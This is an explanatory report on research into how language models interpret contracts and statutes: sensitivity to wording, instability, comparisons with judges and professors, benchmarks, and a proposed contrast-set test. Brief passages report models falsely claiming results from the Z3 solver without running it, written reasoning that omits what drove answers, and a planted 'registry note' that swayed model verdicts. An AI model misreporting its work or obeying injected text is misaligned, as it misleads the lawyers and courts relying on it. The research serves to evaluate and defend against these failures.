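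Contracts add a further difficulty, because a clause can influence an answer without being enough to support it. One confidentiality agreement in the study by Wang and colleagues lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The parties might have settled that in a conversation instead, though many readers would infer the limit from the clause alone.

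When given the plain text, all five models often treated such statements as if they followed from the clause. This error accounted for 12.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, 20.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 30.4% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The model may well have relied on the clause it cited here, but it also relied on an assumption it did not mention. Swapping the clause would not reveal the assumption, because the verdict does depend on the clause.

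This strict standard is hard to apply. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

Wang and colleagues found "scope laundering", a clear form of false attribution in which a model reports a result as if it came from the logic solver Z3 without running the solver. The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding invalid translations. This is easier to prove than a false attribution to a statute, since anyone can run the solver and compare the results.

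To handle the unstated assumptions, they propose using the solver to find the smallest set of extra premises that would make the conclusion follow, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

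## Does rewording a question change the legal answer?

Rewording a question should not change the answer if the facts and the law stay the same. This matters in practice because a few judges have asked chatbots what the words of a contract or statute ordinarily mean, and the way a judge phrases the question could change the answer.

### Ordinary meaning

The ordinary meaning of a legal text is what ordinary speakers would understand it to mean. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that textualists broadly agree on reading statutes this way, and that most of them treat ordinary meaning as at least partly an empirical fact. Judges look for it in their own intuitions, dictionaries, databases of real usage and surveys. Chief Justice Roberts once suggested in oral argument that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most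 useful method.

A judge needs this method only while the meaning is unsettled. After a decision like *Yates*, lower courts must apply the holding, whatever a poll would show. Without such a decision, researchers have no settled answer to check a model against, so they usually compare its answers with ordinary people's or with its own answers to reworded versions of the question.

### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

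In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) proposed that courts use language models to estimate what contracts mean. The same year, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried something similar in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which raised the question of whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy.

Newsom had found the dictionaries unhelpful. A definition of landscaping limited to natural improvements would leave out walkways and accent lights, and one limited to work done for looks would leave out regrading a yard to keep water away from the house. So he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard the same questions, including "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" He described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. The court decided the case on other grounds, so the chatbots'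 answers could not have determined the outcome.

According to Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, his reasons were that models learn from ordinary language, take context into account and are easy to use. He also considered research on them relatively transparent and thought they had advantages over other empirical methods. The risks he noted were that models invent things, miss speech that never reaches the internet, and might be open to manipulation by lawyers.

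Later that year, the question in *United States v. Deleon* was whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" that person under the federal sentencing guidelines. This time Newsom collected several answers from several models and looked for a "common core". In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) suggests extending this method by generating large numbers of answers and sorting them into categories.

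Newsom published the text of his chats, but readers could not check Bard's answers on the same model because Google had replaced it with Gemini three months before the court issued *Snell*. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated his questions about landscaping, the answers from Google's newer models leaned toward a different conclusion from Bard's.

### Nine ways to ask one question

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much the form of a legal question affects a model's answer. They used 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers damage to "car accessories", and an accident damages the driver's GPS. The prompt asks whether the policy covers the damage, based only on how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

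The paper's 2026 revision covers GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. All are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Most had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose such models because Newsom's argument depends on the huge amount of ordinary language in the training data.

Each model answered every scenario in nine forms, and there were 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The table shows how often each form produced the minority answer, which is the answer the model gave to fewer of the nine forms.

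| Form of the question | Gave the minority answer |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Choose an option ("covered" listed first) | 39% |
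| Choose an option ("not covered" listed first) | 24% |

The nine forms led to conflicting conclusions in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations. When the researchers asked the two largest Llama models to agree that the policyholder was not covered, rather than that he was, the share of scenarios the models judged to be covered shifted by 44 and 46 percentage points.

The count of 2,061 makes some models look more erratic than they were, because one odd answer in nine breaks unanimity. GPT-4 reached the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine forms in 125 of the 138 scenarios. People also struggle with questions like "do you disagree that he is not covered?" But even without the four most disruptive forms, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time.

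Some of the small models were probably not using the scenarios. A model that always says "yes" and always picks the first option will favor coverage in five of the nine forms and oppose it in four. The instruction-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios. On the plain yes-or-no question, it answered that every policyholder was covered.

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models with people, using an earlier survey in which about 30 people judged each scenario. They calculated *R*², the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities accounts for. GPT-4 did best, with 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. The largest instruction-tuned Llama reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering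 "covered". The 83% somewhat overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between predicting "covered" and "not covered".

In one scenario, Belinda fills an upstairs bathtub with paint for her sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did, perhaps because paint isn't water. However, the researchers gave GPT-4 the survey's text with an added instruction to consider only how people understand "internal source", and a bathtub is an internal source. The people and the model may therefore have been answering slightly different questions.

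Purushothama and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jonathan Choi (2025), who had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's article. Choi measured how rewording changed the models' relative preference between two readings, and found considerable sensitivity across different models and training methods. With so many paraphrases, a few unusual phrasings can't explain the result. But five scenarios are a narrow sample, and some paraphrases may have changed the legal question, since they could reword even the disputed term.

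### The same question, twenty times

Models can also give different answers to an identically worded question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) started from 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into the facts and the best arguments for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked each of three models which party should win, repeating the same prompt 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero.

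A model was unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

| Model | Unstable questions | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14. Its temperature was fixed at 1, so some variation was expected.

The companies don't disclose enough to establish the cause of the instability. One possibility is that tiny rounding differences between servers occasionally change the answer when a decision is close. Instability was mostly specific to each model, and only 24 questions were unstable for all three. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the arguments differently. For example, in a commercial speech case, it sometimes found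 a restriction broader than necessary and sometimes did not.

Judges had disagreed on these cases, so the rates for routine questions are probably lower. The definition of instability is also strict. A model that gives its less common answer only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of giving it at least once in 20 repetitions. GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer in nearly every repetition on many of their unstable questions.

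### Separating chance from wording

Random instability is not a shortcut. A model takes a shortcut only if the wording makes one answer more likely than another, and a tester can find this out by repeating each version of the question. Suppose a model answers "covered" with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under another. Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*). An answer to the first wording differs from an answer to the second with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the two same-wording rates from this leaves the effect of the wording:

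extra disagreement = (*p* − *q*)²

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a legal question with probability *p* under the original wording and *q* under a reworded version. If *p* and *q* are both 0.7, two answers differ 42% of the time whether or not the tester rewords the question, so rewording adds no disagreement and the model's answers don't depend on the wording. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, answers to different wordings differ 82% of the time and answers to the same wording only 18%, so the model depends heavily on wording.

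An experiment that compares one answer per wording can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation. Some of the verdicts that changed after a paraphrase in Sadhu and colleagues' authority-swap study may therefore have changed by chance. Purushothama and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of sampling an answer. The large shifts they found are good evidence that the form of the question systematically affected these models.

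The nine forms changed only the question at the end, not the policy or the accident, so they don't test whether a model matches phrases in the facts to phrases in the law. That test would have to reword the facts, for example by calling the GPS a "car accessory" in one version and a "navigation device" in the other.

### When wording made little difference

Newer models seem less sensitive to the form of a question. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up study (Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, 2026) in which GPT-5 was relatively robust when it reasoned before answering. Its answers still differed from people's, so a stable answer doesn't necessarily reflect the ordinary meaning.

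*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that changing the narrative around a case barely affected the decisions of eight models on tasks with clear rules. A small search for more manipulative narratives found a shift of only 0.6%, indistinguishable from zero. An extension to immigration cases found a statistically detectable shift of 0.8 percentage points, mostly from one cluster of scenarios and models. The study identifies ambiguous scenarios as a possible exception, and disputes over ordinary meaning are ambiguous almost by definition. The tax questions that stayed stable under paraphrase also had definite answers.

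*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote LegalBench scenarios in the language of a calm layperson and then of a distressed one. The effects on three frontier models varied by model and area of law, and at least one model was almost completely unaffected. To find out whether a client's phrasing matters, a lawyer would therefore have to test the particular model on the relevant kind of question.

### Should courts ask models what words mean?

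Arbel and Hoffman argue that models let courts estimate what the parties intended "cheaply and accurately", using more context than a dictionary provides, and that models can help measure how ambiguous a term is. Kruse (2026) later found some support for this. The study had GPT-4o simulate the 2,835 participants in a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers. But the result concerns one well-known word, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

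James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein reply in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the method has two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to the prompt or system can reverse the answer. The epistemic gap is that even a perfectly stable answer may measure the wrong thing. They compare relying on such an answer to estimating the sun's surface temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. A larger, better-run survey would give a more consistent number, but it would still measure only what those people believe.

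Waldon and colleagues question the assumption that a chatbot can accurately summarize the language in its training data. They show that subtle changes to Newsom's two questions could produce opposite answers. Because they searched for such changes, their results show that manipulation is possible, but not how often a judge would run into the problem by accident. A litigant would have the same incentive to search for wording that changes the answer.

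Part of the disagreement is about how much error a court should accept. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez found that models predicted how people read disputed texts about as well as judges who used dictionaries and traditional rules of interpretation. In cases with a clear lay majority, GPT-4 matched it 83% of the time, which he considers reliable enough to supplement the usual tools. Purushothama and colleagues got the same percentage on their insurance scenarios and consider an error in one case out of six disqualifying. Martínez's comparison with judges matters because a judge who doesn't ask a model will use some other imperfect method.

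Arbel and Hoffman have since tried to answer the epistemic objection. For *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), they hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to choose it from four options, so there was a known right answer. Hoffman's summary in *Contract MadLibs* reports that models chose correctly 88% of the time and lay readers about half the time. Models were still correct 68% of the time without seeing the contract, which means that much of their success came from knowing what such deals usually say.

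In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts, accuracy was 87%, but all six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a standard market term. These are the contract equivalent of conflict cases, and the errors suggest that the models sometimes relied on the usual terms instead of the contract's actual terms. Practicing lawyers scored 37.5% on a contract for bottles, below the lay readers' 61.6%, apparently because they also chose the arrangement they thought was standard in the industry.

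The shared errors also weaken the case for a "common core". *Generative Gap Filling* presents agreement between models as a strength, and such agreement is evidence that their answers aren't purely random. But in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time and with the courts only about half the time. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' judgments of what is reasonable varied less than people's and leaned more toward governments and corporations. Polling more models that share a bias will make the answer look more certain without making it more accurate.

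Waldon and colleagues recommend using models to find arguments about meaning that a judge may have overlooked, and leaving the decision to the judge. An argument that the judge finds sound is useful whatever prompt produced it. Hoffman would admit models' answers as evidence, but only if the party offering them discloses the model, version, prompt and settings, so that the other side can try its own wording.

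## How do the strongest tested models compare with human judges and lawyers?

*Silicon Formalism*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, provides the strongest evidence that some models do more than match phrases. Posner and Saran reran an experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2024) in which 61 US federal judges decided a dispute about a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 of its runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. The judges reached that result 52% of the time.

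### One accident, two possible laws

In the imaginary case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, according to the case materials, and Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

Klerman and Spamann varied three things, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

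- The court sits in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case.
- The accident happens in Kansas and both friends live in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- The materials make either Parker or Rodgers more sympathetic, for example by giving one of them a job as a paramedic.

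The judges had 50 minutes and received findings of fact, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of the authorities the memoranda cited. GPT-5 received the same documents, and Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times.

The South Dakota versions are the closest to conflict cases. Suppose the friends rented the car in Kansas, and Parker was injured in the accident there and spent a long time in a Kansas hospital. Nebraska law still governs Parker's damages, because the South Dakota Supreme Court has not read "most significant relationship" in its ordinary English sense, which would seem to point to Kansas. In *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter*, a South Dakotan fell from the steps of a South Dakota company's bus in Missouri, and the court applied South Dakota law. In *Selle v. Pierce*, one Nebraskan sued another over a defamatory letter mailed to South Dakota, and the court applied Nebraska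 law. Both times, the court preferred the state that the two parties shared to the state where the injury occurred.

In the published example, GPT-5 chose Nebraska and cited both decisions. It explained that Rodgers's move to South Dakota after the accident made no difference and that *Peters v. Peters*, a Hawaii case his side relied on, did not control.

A model with one fixed habit would get only half of the versions right:

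| Approach | Wyoming court, Kansas accident | Wyoming court, Nebraska accident | South Dakota court, Kansas accident | South Dakota court, Nebraska accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct law | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Always the place of the accident | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| Always the parties' home state | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Always avoid the cap | Nebraska | Nebraska | Nebraska | Nebraska |

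GPT-4.1 behaved as if it had the second habit. It was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. A tester who used only the South Dakota versions would have given it a perfect score for interpreting the phrase according to precedent.

The other models fell in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75% and Llama 4 Scout in 50%. No model favored the more sympathetic party.

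Posner and Saran also read GPT-4o's opinions for 21 wrong decisions, all from South Dakota versions with a Nebraska accident. In 12 of them, the model compared where the parties lived after the accident instead of at the time. Six mentioned *Peters*, in which a couple from New York had a car accident in Hawaii. The facts resemble Parker's, but the Hawaii court applied a much vaguer test, and its decision does not bind a court applying South Dakota law. The mentions of *Peters* look like surface matching between cases. None of the 17 judges who made the same wrong choice cited it.

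GPT-5 might have seen the experiment during training, so Posner and Saran asked it to identify the source of the materials. It failed, and several times credited the law professor Cass Sunstein. Their second check relied on the Kansas Supreme Court's 2019 decision to strike down the state's real cap. With the older materials in its prompt, GPT-5 still answered that Kansas had a cap, which suggests that it used the supplied law, as most models did with the altered tax rules. These checks make memorization less likely but can't rule it out.

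### How wrong were the judges?

Overall, 52% of the judges followed the law, but the rate differed greatly between the two courts. It was 77% (10 of 13) among judges with a Wyoming version and 46% (22 of 48) among those with a South Dakota version.

Some of the South Dakota decisions may have been lawful. The "most significant relationship" test comes from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. The Restatement lists several connections for a court to weigh, and says only that the law of the parties' shared home state will "likely" apply. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that a South Dakota judge who applied the law of the accident state was necessarily wrong. One such judge wrote that the shared-home argument "seems trivial in view of the number of Kansas contacts".

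But discretion can't explain every departure from the expected answer. Of the 26 judges who departed from it in South Dakota, 14 made the same mistake as GPT-4o about when to determine where the parties lived. The judges' overall score would be 95% if all 26 decisions were lawful, and 72% if only the 12 without that mistake were. GPT-5 still scored higher in both cases, but by much less than in the headline figures.

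The judges may also have wanted to avoid the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the expected answers required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that some thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman without full compensation, and they ask whether a judge who never departs from the formal law is a better one. Departing from the law for that reason is different from matching phrases, and it may not be a failing.

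The experiment is also weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle other disputes. Its 200 runs repeated eight prompts about one accident, so they show only that GPT-5 answers those prompts reliably, with a true error rate probably below 1.5%. Each prompt contained every authority the model needed, and one side's memorandum argued for the correct answer. GPT-5 had to choose the better of two prepared arguments, which is easier than finding the controlling precedent or noticing that a familiar phrase has a special meaning. On the formal precedent tasks, where it had to find every significant distinction itself, GPT-5 succeeded less than a quarter of the time.

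In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran had used earlier, GPT-4o favored precedent over sympathy, as law students had in the original experiments. Professional judges had given more weight to sympathy and less to precedent.

### Following a rule's text or its purpose

If a model only matched phrases, it would also struggle when a rule's wording and its purpose lead to different answers. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tested this with everyday rules. It revises the 2025 study that discussed the ban on shoes in an apartment. To reduce the risk that models had memorized the published examples, the researchers wrote new ones with the same structure. In one, a restaurant's notice forbids dogs, and the rule's purpose is to stop pets from disturbing customers.

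| New case | Violates the text | Violates the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vicky brings her noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Paula brings her squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Josh brings his friend Lara to lunch | No | No |

A program that only checked for a dog would output that Louis broke the rule and Paula didn't, regardless of the purpose.

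The first experiment compared 115 people with Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, all of which finished training before the new cases existed. The people and models rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in each case had broken the rule. In the new cases, violating the rule's text raised people's ratings by an average of 2.8 points and the models' by 2.6 to 3.5 points. Violating the rule's purpose raised the models' ratings by 2.4 to 3.2 points, nearly as much as violating its text did.

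Nunes and colleagues expected people to treat the new cases just like the old ones, but people gave the text slightly less weight in the new cases, and so did all four models. The models could not have copied this shift from published answers, because there were none. This suggests that they were responding to some of the same features of the stories as people were.

A second experiment tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B with four system prompts and with the rating scale both normal and reversed. The models' average ratings correlated strongly with people's throughout. The median correlation was 0.91 and the lowest was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

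These results show that the models don't rely only on the words of the rule, but they could still be using other kinds of surface matching. Each story states the rule's purpose, and the facts often use related words. A model could connect "disturbing customers" with "squawking" without much understanding of rules. Courts usually have to work out a statute's purpose from its context and history, and may then decide to follow the text anyway. The results also measure agreement with ordinary people's judgment, not a court's.

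Another experiment gave some evidence to the contrary. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have only four seconds to answer, and more on its text when they must wait 15 seconds. Adding a sentence about a time limit to a prompt doesn't change how long a model has to answer, so it should have no effect. It had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, but it changed some of the other six models' answers. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, though both may have been repeating a pattern from the published research. The effects were much less stable across prompts than those of text and purpose.

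The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. These four and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B all responded to both text and purpose. More reasoning effort made no detectable difference for three of the five. Sonnet 5 gave the text about an eighth less weight at high effort than at low effort, and GPT-OSS-120B's judgments also shifted somewhat. In a small sample of written reasoning, the models often argued from the text even when a case violated only the purpose, and they rarely mentioned the purpose, so their reasoning may have left out something that influenced their answers.

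### What law professors preferred

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts in contract law. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools wrote questions that a first-year student might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 of these questions. The professors answered questions they had not written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the course textbook, answered all 40.

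The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and picked the one they would rather give a student. Over 2,918 comparisons, they chose the AI answers over the professors' answers 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers on average. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

The conditions favored the models somewhat. The professors were supposed to spend no more than about three minutes writing each answer, without research. Longer answers tended to win, although the researchers had told the models to roughly match the professors' usual length. Length and other measurable features of style explained only part of the models' advantage, so the content probably mattered too.

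The title of Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* is stronger than the experiment supports. The professors chose between answers rather than marking them right or wrong. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, explained that in law "two opposing arguments can both be good". That is a sensible reason to ask for preferences, but the resulting win rate doesn't measure how often a model misreads a rule. An answer can win because it is clearer than another with the same conclusion, or win even though both make the same mistake.

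Gemini won 74% of its comparisons on the study's ten hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to new facts. Some of them may have been conflict cases, but the researchers did not select or label them as such. The low rate of harmful answers is better evidence, since a contracts professor would probably notice an obvious misreading. It is still indirect, because flagging was optional and covered anything that might mislead a student.

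Salinas and colleagues also ranked newer models, with Claude Opus 4.7 first and ChatGPT 5.4 second. They used another model, Llama 4 Maverick, as the judge instead of the professors. Maverick had predicted the professors' majority choices well, but no professor compared the newer models' answers.

### What counts as reasonable

Many legal tests depend on whether somebody acted reasonably, a standard that offers few surface cues for a model to match. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) used language models to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people make such judgments. Textbooks on negligence emphasize weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, but ordinary people care more about whether someone did what others usually do. The models reproduced that preference, so they were not just repeating textbook language.

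*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and compared their answers with those of about 250 people. The models' typical answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but on some questions the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. When asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, they almost always answered 24.

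The largest gap was on how long the government can hold an immigrant before deportation. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 days for the models. The study interprets this as a sign that models favor the government. The models may instead have recalled a number from the law that they associated with the topic, rather than making a judgment, since federal law generally gives the government 90 days to deport a person after a final order. Similarly, California law presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable.

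That would resemble a shortcut, but the models had little else to use. The prompts contained no facts about a particular landlord or detainee and required only a number, without any reasoning. The results don't show whether a model would still answer 24 hours if a pipe had burst.

### Models released in autumn 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of the strongest models of autumn 2026 on statutory conflict cases, or a comparison of their legal interpretation with that of judges. The experiments on consumer refunds and case holdings included some of these models, but neither experiment tested how a model reads a statute that courts have interpreted. The other available results come from general benchmarks and companies that sell legal software.

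On October 13, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led a public ranking on LegalBench, the benchmark by Guha and colleagues, with 88.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 had 88.5% and Gemini 4 Argon had 88.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was about 1.5 points behind the leader. The small gap may mean that legal ability has improved little, or that many of the questions that models still get wrong have disputed labels, but the overall scores don't show which.

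Newer benchmarks test models on producing finished legal work. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives models 120 tasks from the legal software company Harvey. The models must read files and produce documents, and two other models grade the results against a list of criteria. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 16.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 on 9.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 on 5.0%.

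The two measures differ so much because missing a single criterion fails the whole task. The published totals don't separate mistakes of law from missing details or formatting errors. They also include no scores for human lawyers, who might miss a criterion just as often.

Other benchmarks show the same gap. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of US legal research, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.6% with partial credit in August but got every required element right in only 55.3% of tasks. Artificial Analysis, which tests models on legal documents, reports that OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, released in November, met 94.4% of criteria but fully passed 20.8% of tasks. The full-pass measure also penalizes serious invented content.

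According to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the legal software company Legora ran its own test of GPT-6 Astra by hiding four errors in a set of accounts. The model found all four, including a £500,000 gap in a note about revenue. This is useful to a lawyer checking a company's finances, but the test required checking whether figures agree with each other rather than interpreting a statute.

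Posner and Saran's accident case would be easy to run on the newest models, but it probably couldn't show whether they have improved, because GPT-5 already got every version right.

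## How can the shortcut be detected?

A tester can look for the shortcut by giving a model conflict cases, then changing the law and checking whether the model's answer changes with it. This works on any model the tester can question, even one whose internal workings are secret. Most of the effort goes into preparing the questions, because lawyers have to write them and agree on the answers before testing begins.

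The method adapts contrast sets, an older idea from language research. A contrast set is a group of almost identical questions that can have different answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommended testing models on them. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives an example about two plant genera, Marsilea and Brabejum. One question asks which has more species, and the other asks which has fewer. A model that has merely learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" will get one of them wrong.

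Researchers have also edited legal cases this way. For *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgment prediction, legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, so that the outcome should change too. These edits test whether a model's prediction responds to an important fact. Testing whether a model can interpret a word in a statute requires pairs of cases whose outcomes differ because of what that word means.

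### Building the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose statutory terms that courts have clearly narrowed or widened, and fix the court and the date.
2. For each term, write counterfactual pairs, each with one core case and one conflict case.
3. Have at least two lawyers answer every question independently, before anyone sees a model's answers, and drop the questions on which they disagree.
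4. Put each question to the model with the statute alone, with the statute and the controlling case, and with the statute and an invented case that holds the opposite.
5. Repeat every question in a paraphrase that leaves the facts and the law alone.

For the term "tangible object", the core case might be about a contractor who hears that federal inspectors are coming to examine a bridge. He throws the inspection log into a furnace to obstruct their investigation. In the conflict case, he throws in a cracked bolt instead. Under *Yates*, only the log counts as a tangible object, because nobody uses a bolt to record information. The question should be limited to that term, since another statute might well cover the bolt.

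The invented case could be a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a farmer's tractor, holding that the term covers every physical thing. The term would then cover both the log and the bolt. The prompt has to include an instruction that the supplied authorities govern, because otherwise a model that classifies the decision as possibly fictitious has a good reason to disregard it.

The test should include terms that courts have widened as well as terms they have narrowed. If courts had narrowed every term, a literal reading would always give the answer "covered", and a model that simply tends to say yes would look like a phrase matcher.

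The facts of the invented case should not resemble the question too closely, or the model may copy the case's outcome. In Yao and colleagues' experiment on consumer requests, the recorded outcomes of past cases that nearly copied the request shifted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.6 percentage points. When the past cases were written for a different request, their outcomes shifted the rate by 6.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

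The invented opinion should also state a rule, not a result for the facts in the question, because a model can change its answer to match a result given in the prompt without interpreting any law. Sadhu and colleagues added a bogus "registry note" to human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases. Half of the sample were real violations, so much of this agreement would have happened anyway, but the note changed 18.5% to 41.4% of the verdicts.

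Even irrelevant text can affect an answer, so it is useful to run the model again with an unrelated decision of the same length. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues used a similar control for 150 questions on Bangladeshi statutes in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026). The best of their six small models, Qwen3.5-4B, answered 76.7% correctly with no law in the prompt and 94.0% with five sections that included the governing one. When they replaced the governing section with another from the same act, it scored 79.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the governing section rather than from having more legal text.

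Deleting the holding from the controlling case would not be a neutral control, because the remaining facts can also affect a model's decision, as they did in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

Mahadi and colleagues also show how scoring can go wrong. Extra training seemed to improve Qwen3.5-2B by 50 percentage points when their software accepted only answers in an exact format, but the improvement was 3 points when they read the model's preferred option directly, so the training had mostly taught it the format. They also checked their questions for surface cues and found that a program that always chose the option sharing the most text with the supplied law would get 37% right, compared with 25% for guessing. A tester should run a phrase matcher on the new test too. If it doesn't get every core case right and every conflict case wrong, some of the questions are mislabeled.

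### Four measures and an example

The results give four measures:

- Conflict accuracy is the share of conflict cases that the model gets right.
- The pair score is the share of pairs in which it gets both cases right.
- The literal rate is the share of conflict cases in which it gives the answer that the literal phrase suggests.
- The precedent effect is the share of conflict-case verdicts that change when the invented case replaces the real one, minus the share that change when a paraphrase replaces the original question.

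If the model can only answer yes or no, every wrong answer to a conflict case is the literal answer, so the literal rate gives no information beyond conflict accuracy. Allowing "unclear" as a third answer avoids this problem.

Suppose a model answers 50 pairs with the statute alone. It gets 48 core cases and 30 conflict cases right, and both cases right in 29 pairs. Of its 20 wrong answers to conflict cases, 18 are literal and 2 are "unclear". (All these numbers are invented.)

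| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | (48 + 30) / 100 | 78% |
| Core accuracy | 48 / 50 | 96% |
| Conflict accuracy | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| Pair score | 29 / 50 | 58% |
| Literal rate | 18 / 50 | 36% |

A phrase matcher would get 50% of these questions right but would never get both questions in a pair right. Random guessing between yes and no would get both right in about 25% of the pairs.

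*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* compares a model's pair score with the range of scores possible given its accuracy. The model made 22 mistakes. Its pair score would have been 78% if it had got both cases wrong in 11 pairs, and 56% if each mistake had been in a different pair. The actual score of 58% is near the bottom of this range because, in the pairs it failed, the model usually got the core case right and missed its partner.

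Fifty conflict cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval estimates the range in which the model's true accuracy probably lies, from the observed share *p*, the number of questions *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

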